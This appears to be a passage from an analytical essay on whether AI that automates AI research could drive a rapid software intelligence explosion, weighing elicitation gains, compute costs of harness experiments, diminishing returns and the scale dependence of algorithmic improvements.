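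Elicitation is perhaps the clearest example of work that needs no training experiments. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* counts post-training enhancements and better uses of inference compute as part of the software that AI could improve. These improvements could matter most between training runs. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that training a leading model takes about three months, and estimates that retraining would make the acceleration of AI progress take only about 20% longer. But it considers an explosion in under 10 months unlikely unless training gets faster beforehand or post-training enhancements and more efficient inference bring large gains.

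Harness experiments still use compute. Testing one harness on 100 software tasks at 30 million tokens each would take 3 billion tokens, and each test uses more tokens as agents take on longer tasks.

Easy improvements may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues compare AI research to picking apples, with agents that quickly take everything within reach and then find little more. Adding agents of the same ability would only exhaust the easy improvements sooner. The plateau in METR's test is consistent with this, although a more capable model might find further improvements.

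Another reply to Forethought is that many improvements depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate an extreme version with

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until T grows.

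They also offer the counterargument that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit the existing scale, as academic laboratories already do.

Both arguments are about training algorithms, but similar ones could apply to elicitation. Step-by-step prompting helped the largest PaLM model a great deal but did not help the smallest. Some future techniques may likewise work only on models that nobody could train with today's compute. Others might work on existing models but go undiscovered while developers can wait for the next model instead.

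Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that, once AI can fully automate AI research, software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years' worth of progress. The estimate compares AI training with human learning and then adds plausible gains from better data and learning algorithms, which Davidson and Houlden say involves a fair amount of guesswork. Most of those gains would require training new models, so the range gives little idea of how much a fixed set of weights could improve.
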